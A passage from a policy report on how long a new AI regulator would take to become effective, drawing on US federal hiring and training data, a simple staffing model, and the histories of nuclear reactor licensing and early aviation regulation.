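These differences affect lead time. SAFE needs the most government experts, and most of its measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of AI. Yet that schedule is ambitious compared with the CFPB's record. The bureau took 24 months to reach its first enforcement action, even with transferred staff and generous pay. If the government used private verifiers, it would have to hire fewer people, but it would still need some who can tell a good verifier from a bad one.

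A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which *Politico* published in October, would have required less of the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that it put the Commerce Department in charge but let evaluators certify themselves and gave the department no power to set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have deferred to the department's judgment. Such an office could open quickly because it would have few duties. Hashim attributes the design to the company's fear that the executive branch would act capriciously, and a court would offer some protection against a politically motivated order. But the department would need strong evidence and experienced staff to win a case quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked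 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

While Congress debates, the administration has used existing institutions. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps since April 2026 amount to a licensing regime in practice, even though an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any intent to create one. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. No statute could produce audits so soon, but a later president could abandon the policy without asking Congress.

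### One AI regulator or many

The best argument for a dedicated regulator is that some of AI's dangers are not specific to any sector. A model that can break into computer networks or help make a weapon is dangerous before any hospital or bank buys it, and sometimes while only its developer is using it. A medicines or banking regulator has no authority at that stage. A single body could also bring the few available experts together instead of leaving ten regulators to compete for them, and its head would have no older duties to put ahead of AI.

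Defenders of sector regulators reply that most harm will occur in particular uses, where knowledge of the field matters more than knowledge of models. A medical regulator knows what harm a wrong diagnosis can do, already has the right to inspect the manufacturer, and can begin this year. A central regulator would oversee only a handful of large developers, which would make it easier for them to influence it, and if it failed there might be no other agency to notice.

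The first reply is convincing for uses of AI but does not answer the argument about models. Britain's approach has left a gap in the regulation of models, and more training for its medical inspectors would not close it. The worry about influence is more serious. A regulator outside any department might better resist pressure from companies and ministers, but legal protections for its independence can fail. Congress protected the CFPB's director from dismissal, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will.

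Governments can also combine the two, with a central body for the most capable models and sector regulators for their uses. This is roughly what the EU has done, but within 16 months of the Act's entry into force the Commission wanted to redraw the boundary, which suggests that the division is hard to get right the first time. For the central body, the quickest credible start is probably to give an existing testing unit statutory powers, money and better pay, since its staff could keep working while the rules are written. Its capacity would still limit its authority. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that requires CAISI to test models before release but lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. If CAISI had too few testers to meet the deadline, developers could release models it had not finished testing.

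## Recruiting, training and keeping technical staff

A new office that a statute requires to finish its rules within 180 days must first find engineers to write and apply them, persuade them to accept government pay and train them. Some will leave before they become productive. For a technical agency, recruiting and training staff is often the longest of the steps that determine how soon it can operate.

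### From an approved budget to the first day at work

A US federal agency that wants to hire an engineer to test AI models needs Congress to fund the post and its own leaders to approve it, which can take longer than finding the engineer. In 2025 a hiring freeze limited agencies to filling mission-critical roles, according to the OPM, the government's personnel office. The CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026) notes that the government also had a record lapse in funding that autumn. Agencies must now submit headcount plans each year, and FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing* reports that OPM had wanted only one hire for every four departures.

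The official hiring statistics leave this stage out. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* measure the time from when a manager's need for a new employee is validated to the employee's first day. During that time, the agency advertises the post, assesses applicants, makes an offer and checks the candidate's background. The whole process took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, against a target of 80, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists (2024) divides the average into 55 days to an accepted offer and 46 more to the start date.

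The US government has made little lasting progress on hiring speed for more than a decade. Federal News Network's *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough* (2011) reported that the average time to hire had fallen from roughly 180 days to just over 100, when the target was already 80. These averages cover very different jobs, and some agencies calculate them badly. The GAO Office of Inspector General's *Time to Hire* (2026) found that GAO took about 103 days to fill its most important kinds of post, and that its internal figures had left out about 30% of those hires and used inaccurate start dates.

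Hiring quickly is of little use if the agency chooses the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists found that, for 90% of openly advertised federal posts, agencies assessed applicants using only a self-rating questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. A personnel officer who has never trained a model will struggle to tell a good AI engineer from one who is merely confident. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at Britain's AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that standardised interview panels and name-blind recruitment, though well meant, can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills.

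Posts that involve classified information also require a security clearance. A new Top Secret clearance in the United States took about eight months in 2024. Wallich says the British process is also lengthy and can prevent experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. This is a serious restriction in a field that recruits worldwide.

An engineer who needs two years of training will qualify about 27 months after the manager's request if they can start on unclassified work, or about 34 months after it if they have to wait for their clearance. An agency can therefore save more time by having unclassified work ready than by meeting OPM's 80-day target.

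### From the first day to qualification

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually explicit system for training and qualifying recruits. They study on their own, take classes and work alongside experienced staff. Most then take an oral examination. For inspectors stationed at reactors, a board of at least three members asks how they would handle situations they are likely to meet. A fully qualified inspector can do the full range of inspections independently, with routine supervision.

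Inspectors who check plants' accounts of their nuclear material can take more than two years to qualify, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025). The auditors also looked for the records of 148 employees in posts that required a qualification, and found that 41, more than a quarter, were still in training. The sample was not random, so the share may differ elsewhere in the agency.

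FDA officials told GAO that it takes two to three years to fully train a clinical research investigator and about two years for a food investigator (*FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*). Both are inspectors, and GAO gives no equivalent figure for the reviewers who judge drug applications. An earlier GAO summary put the training of research investigators at up to a year, perhaps because it counted only the first part of their training.

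New safety inspectors at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) take initial courses lasting one to 15 weeks, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025) reports that patent examiners start as juniors, gain authority with each promotion, and usually take several years to become primary examiners, who can sign decisions alone.

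| Post | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC material accounting inspector | Can exceed 2 years | Qualification |
| FDA clinical research investigator | 2 to 3 years | Full training |
| FDA food investigator | About 2 years | Full training |
| FAA safety inspector | 1 to 15 weeks | Initial courses only |
| Patent examiner | Usually several years | Promotion to primary examiner |
| IAEA safeguards inspector | Several months | Introductory course only |

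The FAA's figure looks short partly because it excludes learning on the job. In its guidance, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, calls for on-the-job training in every task an inspector will perform alone. The FAA also recruits people who already know aircraft. New employees in its safety organisation are 46 years old on average, so airlines and manufacturers have already done much of their training. An AI agency can also recruit experienced researchers, but few of them will have experience of inspection.

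Agencies can save some of this time. In June 2025 the NRC (2025) issued a training programme for resident inspectors that tests their competence and requires few formal courses. It also lets managers qualify experienced reviewers based on their previous work. But short-staffed agencies may be tempted to skip qualification altogether. In 2023 the NRC's inspector general found resident inspectors examining spent-fuel stores without the proper qualification, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) reported FAA inspectors working without appropriate or current credentials.

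### A simple staffing model

Suppose an agency hires *h* people a year, each needs *τ* years of training, and a share *a* of the qualified staff leaves each year. Nobody qualifies before *τ*. After that, the number of qualified staff grows by *h* a year minus the departures, which increase as the staff grows. After *t* years the agency has

Q(t) = (h/a)(1 − e^(−a(t − τ)))

qualified people. The number approaches a ceiling of *h/a*, at which departures equal new arrivals. The table shows an agency that hires 40 people a year and trains each for 18 months. The last two columns drop the formula's assumption that nobody leaves during training.

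| Share leaving each year | Time to 100 qualified staff | Ceiling | Time to 100 if trainees leave at the same rate | Ceiling if trainees leave too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 years | 400 | 4.9 years | 344 |
| 30% | 6.1 years | 133 | Never | 85 |

The last two columns are probably more realistic. In fiscal year 2023, 33,802 federal employees quit with less than a year's service, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 30% of this agency's trainees and qualified staff leave each year, it will never have 100 people who can work alone, even if it always recruits on schedule.

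The FAA's plans assume losses close to the 10% case. It expects to lose an average of 292 safety inspectors a year over the next decade, and it had about 2,850 below supervisor level at the end of fiscal year 2025. But in that year it lost 424 and hired 338. The IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years, though it makes exceptions. If it applied the limit strictly, about a seventh would leave each year even if nobody resigned.

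In the model, reducing departures or recruiting more people saves much more time than hiring each person faster. Cutting the time to hire from 101 days to 80 gives the agency its hundredth qualified employee three weeks sooner. Shortening the training by six months saves six months. Reducing annual departures from 30% to 10% saves about 21 months, even if no trainees leave. If annual departures stayed at 30%, doubling recruitment would save about three years, but only if the agency had enough people to train the recruits.

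### The shortage of trainers

An agency that hires 40 people a year and trains each for 18 months has 60 trainees at any time. If an experienced employee can supervise two of them, the agency needs 30 supervisors from the start. A new agency that borrows ten experts can take only 20 trainees. If nobody leaves, it will have 30 qualified people after 18 months and can then train 60 at once. More money for salaries wouldn't speed up the first round, but borrowing more experts would. The experts also have less time for inspections or reviews while they teach.

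Established agencies also have trouble training and keeping technical staff. GAO's *Aviation Training* found that the FAA's airworthiness inspectors received only half of their planned training in 1988 because there were too few qualified instructors and courses. Rawson reports in *CDER's Generational Shift* that after a hiring surge at the FDA, 38% of the reviewers in its Office of New Drugs had less than two years' experience. The FDA also lost drug investigators faster than it could replace them, and it told GAO that the inexperience of the remaining workforce had limited the number of inspections.

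Vacancies can also change how the remaining inspectors work. The Transportation Department's deputy inspector general told Congress that a third of inspector posts were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, and that the FAA sometimes dealt with shortages by remotely inspecting what an inspector would normally need to see in person (Behm, 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*).

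### How the TSA hired its screeners in a year

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is the best-known example of a government hiring fast. The aviation security law of 19 November 2001 gave it one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. Congress exempted the agency from most of the usual personnel rules, and a contractor processed more than a million applications. TSA hired more than 50,000 screeners and essentially met the deadline.

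Hiring this quickly was expensive, and the contractor's bill rose from an expected $104 million to more than $700 million. Many screeners started work before their background checks were complete, and by mid-2003 TSA had dismissed about 1,200 of them because of what the checks found. In 2004 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that federal screeners and the private screeners still working at a few airports had performed about equally poorly in covert tests. Meeting its staffing target in a year was weak evidence that TSA was effective.

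TSA's experience shows that a frightened government can suspend ordinary hiring procedures. But a screener needed only a high school diploma or a year of relevant experience, so millions of people were eligible. The law required 40 hours of classroom teaching and 60 hours on the job, which a recruit could finish in a few weeks. Airports had been screening passengers for decades, and instructors could teach the same procedures to large classes. An agency hiring people to find unknown faults in AI models has a much smaller pool of candidates and can't write down most of the job in advance.

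Air traffic control is a closer comparison, because training is long and many trainees fail. In 1988 the FAA took an average of 11.5 months to get a candidate to its academy, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing*. AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* reports that a campaign in early 2025 to "supercharge" recruitment attracted more than 10,000 applications but brought only about 600 trainees into the academy. In fiscal year 2024, more than 30% of trainees failed there. The government wants 8,900 new controllers by 2028, according to AIN (2026), and publicity alone won't be enough to meet that target.

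### Faster hiring and better pay

*Direct-hire authority* lets a US agency appoint qualified applicants without the usual ranking when there is a severe shortage or a critical need. OPM extended it to several kinds of AI specialist in December 2023, and the FAA received a similar power for its safety inspectors in fiscal year 2025. But the Federation of American Scientists found that 26% of federal hiring managers didn't know what hiring flexibilities they had. In Britain, AISI has piloted "Class Approvals", which Wallich says allow quicker hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. Both methods shorten selection but not clearance or training.

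Special pay helps with recruitment but doesn't always keep people. In 2022 the FDA raised its salary range for research investigators and offered to repay up to $60,000 of student loans for those who stayed at least three years. In 2023 it hired 23 investigators and lost 11, according to Fierce Biotech, compared with three hired and 11 lost in 2018. Low pay was only part of the problem, as investigators also disliked the constant travel. The FAA offers $25,000 bonuses to certain inspectors who take posts in hard-to-staff locations and agree to stay for three years.

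AISI advertised research posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000, well above normal civil service pay but far below what leading AI companies offer. Wallich argues that AISI's mission still attracts strong technical people, but that rigid promotion rules frustrate them once they join. This suggests that an agency should promote engineers without making them managers, which may be cheaper than matching company salaries.

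Temporary staff can arrive sooner. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profit organisations, but not from companies, for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The Office of Personnel Management launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to bring technologists into government for about two years, and its *News Releases* show that it added a cybersecurity role in April 2026. Temporary staff are useful for testing AI models if they already have the skills, but they are a poor choice for a job that requires two years of training, because they would leave just as they qualified.

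Contractors can also start quickly, but they can be expensive and may take their knowledge with them when the contract ends. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has said that many are really full-time employees who cost 25% to 100% more than federal staff, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements*. Fellowships enlarge the supply of candidates, which takes longer. Wallich now manages the Astra Fellowship, which trains AI safety researchers and is meant to make specialists easier for employers to find.

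None of these tools helps much if a government is shedding experts at the same time. The US cyber agency CISA, for example, lost roughly a third of its staff, according to *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Recruits from the companies they will oversee

Most of the people who best understand frontier AI models work for the companies that build them. A recruit from one of these companies may own its shares, have friends there, share its view of which risks matter or hope to return. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, which suggests that the prospect of a job can influence an official's decisions.

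Defenders of industry recruitment reply that an agency without industry recruits would depend on the companies to explain their own products. Similar concerns arise in established fields such as aviation. FAA inspectors can't accept free technical training from the firms they oversee, and the National Academies' *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007) reports that some people in aviation think this makes it harder for inspectors to keep up with new equipment. US law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit may have to sell shares or stay out of some cases.

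These rules are harder to apply in AI because there are so few leading developers. If an agency oversees five companies and half of its testers came from one of them, it may have too few people left to test that company's models. It could reduce the problem by recruiting from several companies and from universities. It could also let industry recruits run tests while someone else decides whether to block a model.

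A ban on hiring from AI companies would do nothing about officials who hope to join one later. A waiting period before they could join would address that more directly, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people the agency most needs.

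## Learning to judge a new technology: nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

A trained reviewer still needs something to compare a new design with. When the US government began licensing nuclear power stations in the 1950s, nobody had run a commercial one for long, and its reviewers had little evidence beyond a few government test reactors. They were issuing permits within two years. After 25 years of licensing, an accident revealed an important danger that they had largely overlooked.

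### The first licensing system

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, after almost a year of argument. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes this as largely a struggle over civilian or military control. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act kept nuclear materials and technology under government control, so there were no private reactors to license. A new Act in 1954 ended the government's monopoly and required the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards, while the agency continued to make weapons.

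The AEC set up a regulatory staff soon afterwards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the staff drafted its first rules quickly. For radiation doses, it could adopt limits that a committee of American experts had been refining since the 1930s. No such body of knowledge existed for reactors. Manufacturers were proposing several rival designs, and nobody knew how some metals would behave after years of radiation, so the staff judged each application separately.

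Congress divided licensing into two stages. A utility first needed a construction permit, for which the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate at that site without undue risk to the public. The utility could leave some technical questions open during construction, but had to settle them before receiving an operating licence.

The AEC also had the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts that had originally advised it on the government's own reactors. Walker (1992) writes in *Containing the Atom* that the committee at first had more prestige than the staff. By 1964 it had 15 members and usually met for three days a month. The staff examined the whole application, including the site, the design calculations and the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The ACRS focused on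 what was new in the design. A three-member board then held a public hearing, and the commissioners could review its decision. The staff and the ACRS examined the plant again before it could operate.

Reviewers coped with their ignorance by assuming the worst probable conditions in an accident, requiring backup equipment and preferring sites far from cities. The ACRS chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

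### The Fermi reactor dispute

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor in Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and engineers knew much less about it than about water-cooled reactors. The ACRS reported privately that there was too little information to be confident that the plant could run at that site without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could answer its questions on schedule.

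In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he intended to go to the plant's groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the plant. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the ACRS's doubts. The AEC refused to show the ACRS's report to Michigan's governor. It offered the report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, only if the committee kept it secret.

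The AEC's own staff was more optimistic, because the company had agreed to carry out tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

The commissioners had a reasonable defence, since the company could not load fuel until it had answered the open questions. The Supreme Court accepted this reading of the law in 1961. But a regulator finds it harder to refuse an operating licence once a company has spent years building the plant. The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

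The dispute changed the licensing process within a year. In 1957 Congress gave the ACRS a basis in law, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three measures but accepted them because they were attached to a bill it wanted, which provided government accident insurance for reactor owners.

### When orders outran experience

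In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less, yet manufacturers were soon selling plants of 800 and 1,000 megawatts. By the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors without seeing how one of even Oyster Creek's size performed.

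Construction permits still came quickly at the start of the rush. Northern States Power ordered a 545-megawatt reactor for Monticello, Minnesota, in August 1966 and immediately applied to the AEC. It received its permit on 19 June 1967 and began building the same day, according to Atomic Insights' *Ten months to obtain an AEC construction permit*. Nobody opposed the plant at that stage, but opponents later contested its operating licence, which came about a year late. Monticello entered service in June 1971.

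Later applicants waited much longer, as the averages compiled by Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), show.

| Year of application | Applications | Average wait for a construction permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 16 | 13.0 months |
| 1967 | 25 | 13.0 months |
| 1968 | 12 | 23.0 months |
| 1969 | 11 | 28.4 months |
| 1970 | 17 | 37.7 months |
| 1971 | 12 | 34.5 months |
| 1972 | 6 | 24.2 months |
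| 1973 | 24 | 26.8 months |

One cause was a shortage of reviewers. The AEC's reactor licensing division had 32 engineers reviewing applications in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. Then Presidents Johnson and Nixon limited federal hiring. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its licensing and inspection caseload by about 600%, so each employee had almost five times as much work.

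The larger reactors also made it less certain that the containment building would hold in a severe accident. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel continues to give off heat and can melt if it loses its cooling water. Experts were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold even if the fuel melted. Larger cores produced more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. The ACRS pressed the AEC to study the problem, and in October 1967 a task force concluded that a melted core could break through containment if the emergency cooling failed. Reviewers now had to be sure that the emergency cooling would work, but they had very little experimental evidence about it.

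### Writing down what reviewers had learned

In its early years, the AEC relied on staff memory and the files of past cases for much of its knowledge of how to review a reactor. GAO examined the licensing process in 1971 at the Joint Committee's request and found that new reviewers had usually worked in the nuclear industry for years but received no formal training from the AEC. Most spent six months to a year working under an experienced colleague, although two were given primary responsibility for an application within a month of joining.

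The AEC created a division to write safety standards in 1967, but in fiscal year 1971 the division's professional staff spent only 20% of their time on that work, because managers gave priority to individual applications. In February 1971 the AEC adopted a final set of 64 general design criteria, which specified what a design had to achieve. The AEC acknowledged in the regulations that the list was incomplete, and industry representatives told GAO that the criteria were too vague.

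The lack of guidance wasted a lot of time. Reviewers took about five and a half months to send an applicant their first questions, and project leaders estimated that 50% to 80% of these asked only for information missing from the application. In the four cases that GAO studied closely, applicants then took about three months to reply. The AEC could therefore be eight months into a review before it had a complete application. In 1968 an official compiled the questions that reviewers had been asking, but the division never gave the list to applicants. One reason its director gave was that a private firm was planning to sell a similar list.

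The licensing division began work in 1969 on a standard review plan that would set out what reviewers should check and what evidence they should accept. Only one person worked on it, and by late 1971 other duties had kept him from doing much on the plan for eight months. The AEC spent about $1.1 million on a computer system for handling safety data, then abandoned it before any reviewer had used it. A standard review plan appeared in 1975, 21 years after the 1954 Act.

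The managers understandably put applications ahead of guidance, since utilities were waiting for decisions. But good guidance would have saved time on every later application, while reviewing one application helped only that applicant. The AEC would probably have had to reserve staff for writing guidance before the rush began, when utilities were submitting about four applications a year.

### The emergency cooling hearings

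Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to build a test reactor in Idaho to study what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. The project suffered from weak management and a change of design, and the AEC diverted some of its money to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the emergency coolant away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

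The model was too different from a power reactor to prove that real systems would fail, but nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations reviewers relied on. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and in June 1971 issued interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. When news of the tests came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an activist group, attacked the criteria as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its reservations.

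The AEC decided to settle the question for all plants at once instead of arguing about it at every licensing hearing. Hearings on the rule began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, with more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule, which came more than six years after the task force's report, made what Walker and Wellock call small but important revisions to the interim criteria. The Idaho reactor did not run its first major loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when the core stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted. More reviewers could have processed applications faster in the meantime, but they would still have lacked the evidence from that test.

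### Who caused the delays

Defenders of the regulator blame others for much of the time it took to build a reactor. *Nuclear regulation*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, concludes that before 1972 supplier bottlenecks were as bad as licensing bottlenecks, and that utilities caused the delays after 1974. Cohen notes that electricity demand no longer matched the utilities' forecasts after the 1973 oil embargo, and cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that financing was the main cause of 20% of construction delays.

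In July 1971 a federal appeals court also added to the AEC's work by ruling, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the agency had to make its own full assessment of each plant's effect on the environment. The AEC then had to review plants already operating or under construction as well as new applications.

These explanations account well for the long gap between ordering a reactor and switching it on, but not for the first big increase in review times. GAO found that the average time from an application to the staff's published safety evaluation rose from under eight months for permits issued in fiscal year 1967 to just over 16 months in fiscal year 1971, which ended three weeks before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The ruling probably did lengthen the wait for utilities that applied in 1970, many of which were still waiting when it came.

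Cohen studied licensing cases from 1966 to 1978 and found that permit delays came mainly from the staff's work on substantive safety and environmental questions. Opponents of nuclear power tried to delay permits with procedural tactics but mostly failed. The regulator was therefore responsible for much of the delay, though it had good reason to be uncertain about the new reactors. Utilities also contributed by submitting incomplete applications. Peter Morris, who ran the licensing division, said in 1967 that his staff could approve an unopposed "perfect application" in seven months but had never received one.

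Total project times are a poor measure of how long a regulator needs. The owners of the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts applied in 1956 and received an operating licence in 1960. The owners of Seabrook in New Hampshire applied in 1973 and did not receive theirs until 1990, partly because neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation.

### Separating the regulator from the promoter

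In fiscal year 1971 the AEC spent about $14 million, or 0.6% of the roughly $2.3 billion it received, on regulation. Its leaders wanted safe reactors, since an accident could ruin the industry, but they were under pressure to get reactors built. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The Fermi permit and the diversion of money from safety research suggest that the AEC sometimes put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety.

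After the Fermi dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered separating the two jobs but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. This was a serious objection because most reactor experts then worked for the AEC or its contractors. The AEC tried partial remedies instead, giving the regulatory staff its own director in 1961 and moving it to a separate building in 1963. In 1970 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, and its director of regulation remarked that the agency had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulator might be appropriate "in five or ten years".

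By the early 1970s, critics distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and utilities were angry about delays. After the oil embargo, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that would focus on licensing and presumably speed it up. President Ford signed the law dividing the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its regulatory half began work as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC could open after only 100 days because it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and pending cases.

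The NRC had the final word on safety and no reactor programme of its own to protect, but elected politicians could still press it to promote nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he dismissed a sitting commissioner, the first such dismissal in the agency's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes the rewriting as part of an effort to build more reactors.

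### What Three Mile Island exposed

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the control panel did not show clearly what was happening. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant and reduced the emergency flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

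The AEC and the NRC had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe, and the long argument over emergency cooling had concentrated on that case. They had paid much less attention to small faults that operators could make worse. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 was a warning of this danger. A relief valve stuck open and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, pursued the matter for months and took his concerns to two commissioners less than a week before the Pennsylvania accident. The NRC had an employee who could recognise the danger, but no reliable way to turn his knowledge into instructions to other plants.

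The NRC also struggled during the emergency. Its chairman feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and news of his fear alarmed people nearby. The NRC then found that the vessel held too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

The older safety requirements did keep the accident from becoming a public health disaster. The regulator had failed to foresee how the core might melt, but it had required several layers of protection, and containment held. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

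The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It tightened the training and testing of operators, required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant, and set up an office to study faults reported at operating reactors. It also increased the number of resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant, to at least two per site.

### When the regulator became effective

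The date depends on which milestone is used, as it did for the hypothetical agency at the start. The AEC had no formal qualification for reviewers, so the table begins with the first permits.

| Milestone | Date | Years after the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| First construction permits | 1956 | 2 |
| First major refusal that a utility obeyed | 1964 | 10 |
| Permits in about a year | Until about 1967, then lost | 13 |
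| Published standard review plan | 1975 | 21 |
| A system for finding faults across all plants | Early 1980s | More than 25 |

The refusal concerned Bodega Bay in California, where a utility wanted to build a reactor close to the San Andreas fault. In October 1964 the AEC's staff judged the site unsuitable, although the ACRS was willing to accept it, and the utility withdrew within days. Local protesters had fought the plant for years, so the staff's judgment was not the only reason for the withdrawal. Still, the staff was now confident enough to overrule the experts it had once depended on.

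The AEC's speed in the mid-1960s is weaker evidence that it was effective, because it was approving large reactors on the assumption that containment would survive a melted core. Its own task force soon rejected that assumption.

The early 1980s are the earliest we can reasonably say the United States had a regulator that could systematically find serious faults before they did harm, and even that may be too early. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and NRC inspectors had missed the damage. By the time the NRC had a written review plan and a way to learn from operating plants, utilities had stopped ordering reactors. It received no applications for construction permits after 1978, so reviewers had little chance to use their new methods on new projects.

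## Inspecting and certifying a growing industry: US aviation regulation

Aviation regulators had plenty of experience to learn from, unlike reviewers of nuclear reactors. When Congress passed the first federal law on aviation safety in 1926, Americans had been flying for more than twenty years and fatal crashes were routine. The new regulators issued their first licences within a year, but took more than four decades to bring the traffic around the busiest airports under control.

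### The parts of the system

| Part | What it does | Federal start |
|---|---|---|
| Field inspection | Checks aircraft, pilots and companies against the rules | December 1926 |
| Type certificate | Approves the design of an aircraft | March 1927 |
| Pilot licence | Confirms that a person is fit and competent to fly | April 1927 |
| Airline certificate | Approves a company's crews, maintenance and operations | 1930 |
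| Air traffic control between airports | Keeps aircraft apart | July 1936 |
| Accident investigation | Finds causes and recommends changes | 1926, under a separate board from 1938 |

The type certificate saves the most work, because once the regulator has approved a design, inspectors need only check that each aircraft matches it and is in safe condition. Licences and certificates show that their holders met the standard at the time of issue, so field inspectors have to check that the holders still meet it. Accident investigators look for dangers that the rules don't cover.

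### The first licences

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, and William MacCracken took charge of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch that August. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* dates the first official inspection of an aircraft to 7 December and the first regulations to 31 December. The branch issued its first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster biplane, on 29 March 1927 and its first pilot licence on 6 April, less than 11 months after the Act. It had certified nine designs by the end of June 1927 and 287 by January 1930.

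The industry made this speed possible by asking for regulation, which it thought would help it win customers. MacCracken was a former army pilot and an airline's lawyer, and he had helped draft the Act. Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover also gave much of the work to existing parts of his department, such as the Bureau of Lighthouses, which took charge of the lighted beacons that pilots followed at night. Aircraft owners and pilots who applied by 1 May 1927 could keep operating until July while they waited for a decision, according to the FAA's chronology, so the branch didn't have to ground the industry in the meantime.

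But the early certificates are weak evidence of how well the branch could judge safety. MacCracken offered the first pilot licence to Orville Wright, promising to waive the examination, and later received it himself. Enforcement was weak too. Field inspectors had to examine pilots, inspect aircraft, investigate accidents and enforce traffic rules. According to the FAA's history of its lawyers, the branch let 54% of violators go without a penalty in fiscal year 1928. The law allowed a fine of $500, but the usual fine was $25, and most of those fined were drunk pilots. The branch later set up an enforcement section consisting of a chief, an assistant and a clerk.

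The industry was also growing quickly. The Census Bureau's *Airports, Aircraft, Pilots, and Miles Flown* counts 2,740 civil aircraft at the end of 1927 and 9,922 two years later. The workforce grew even faster, according to FAA employment records.

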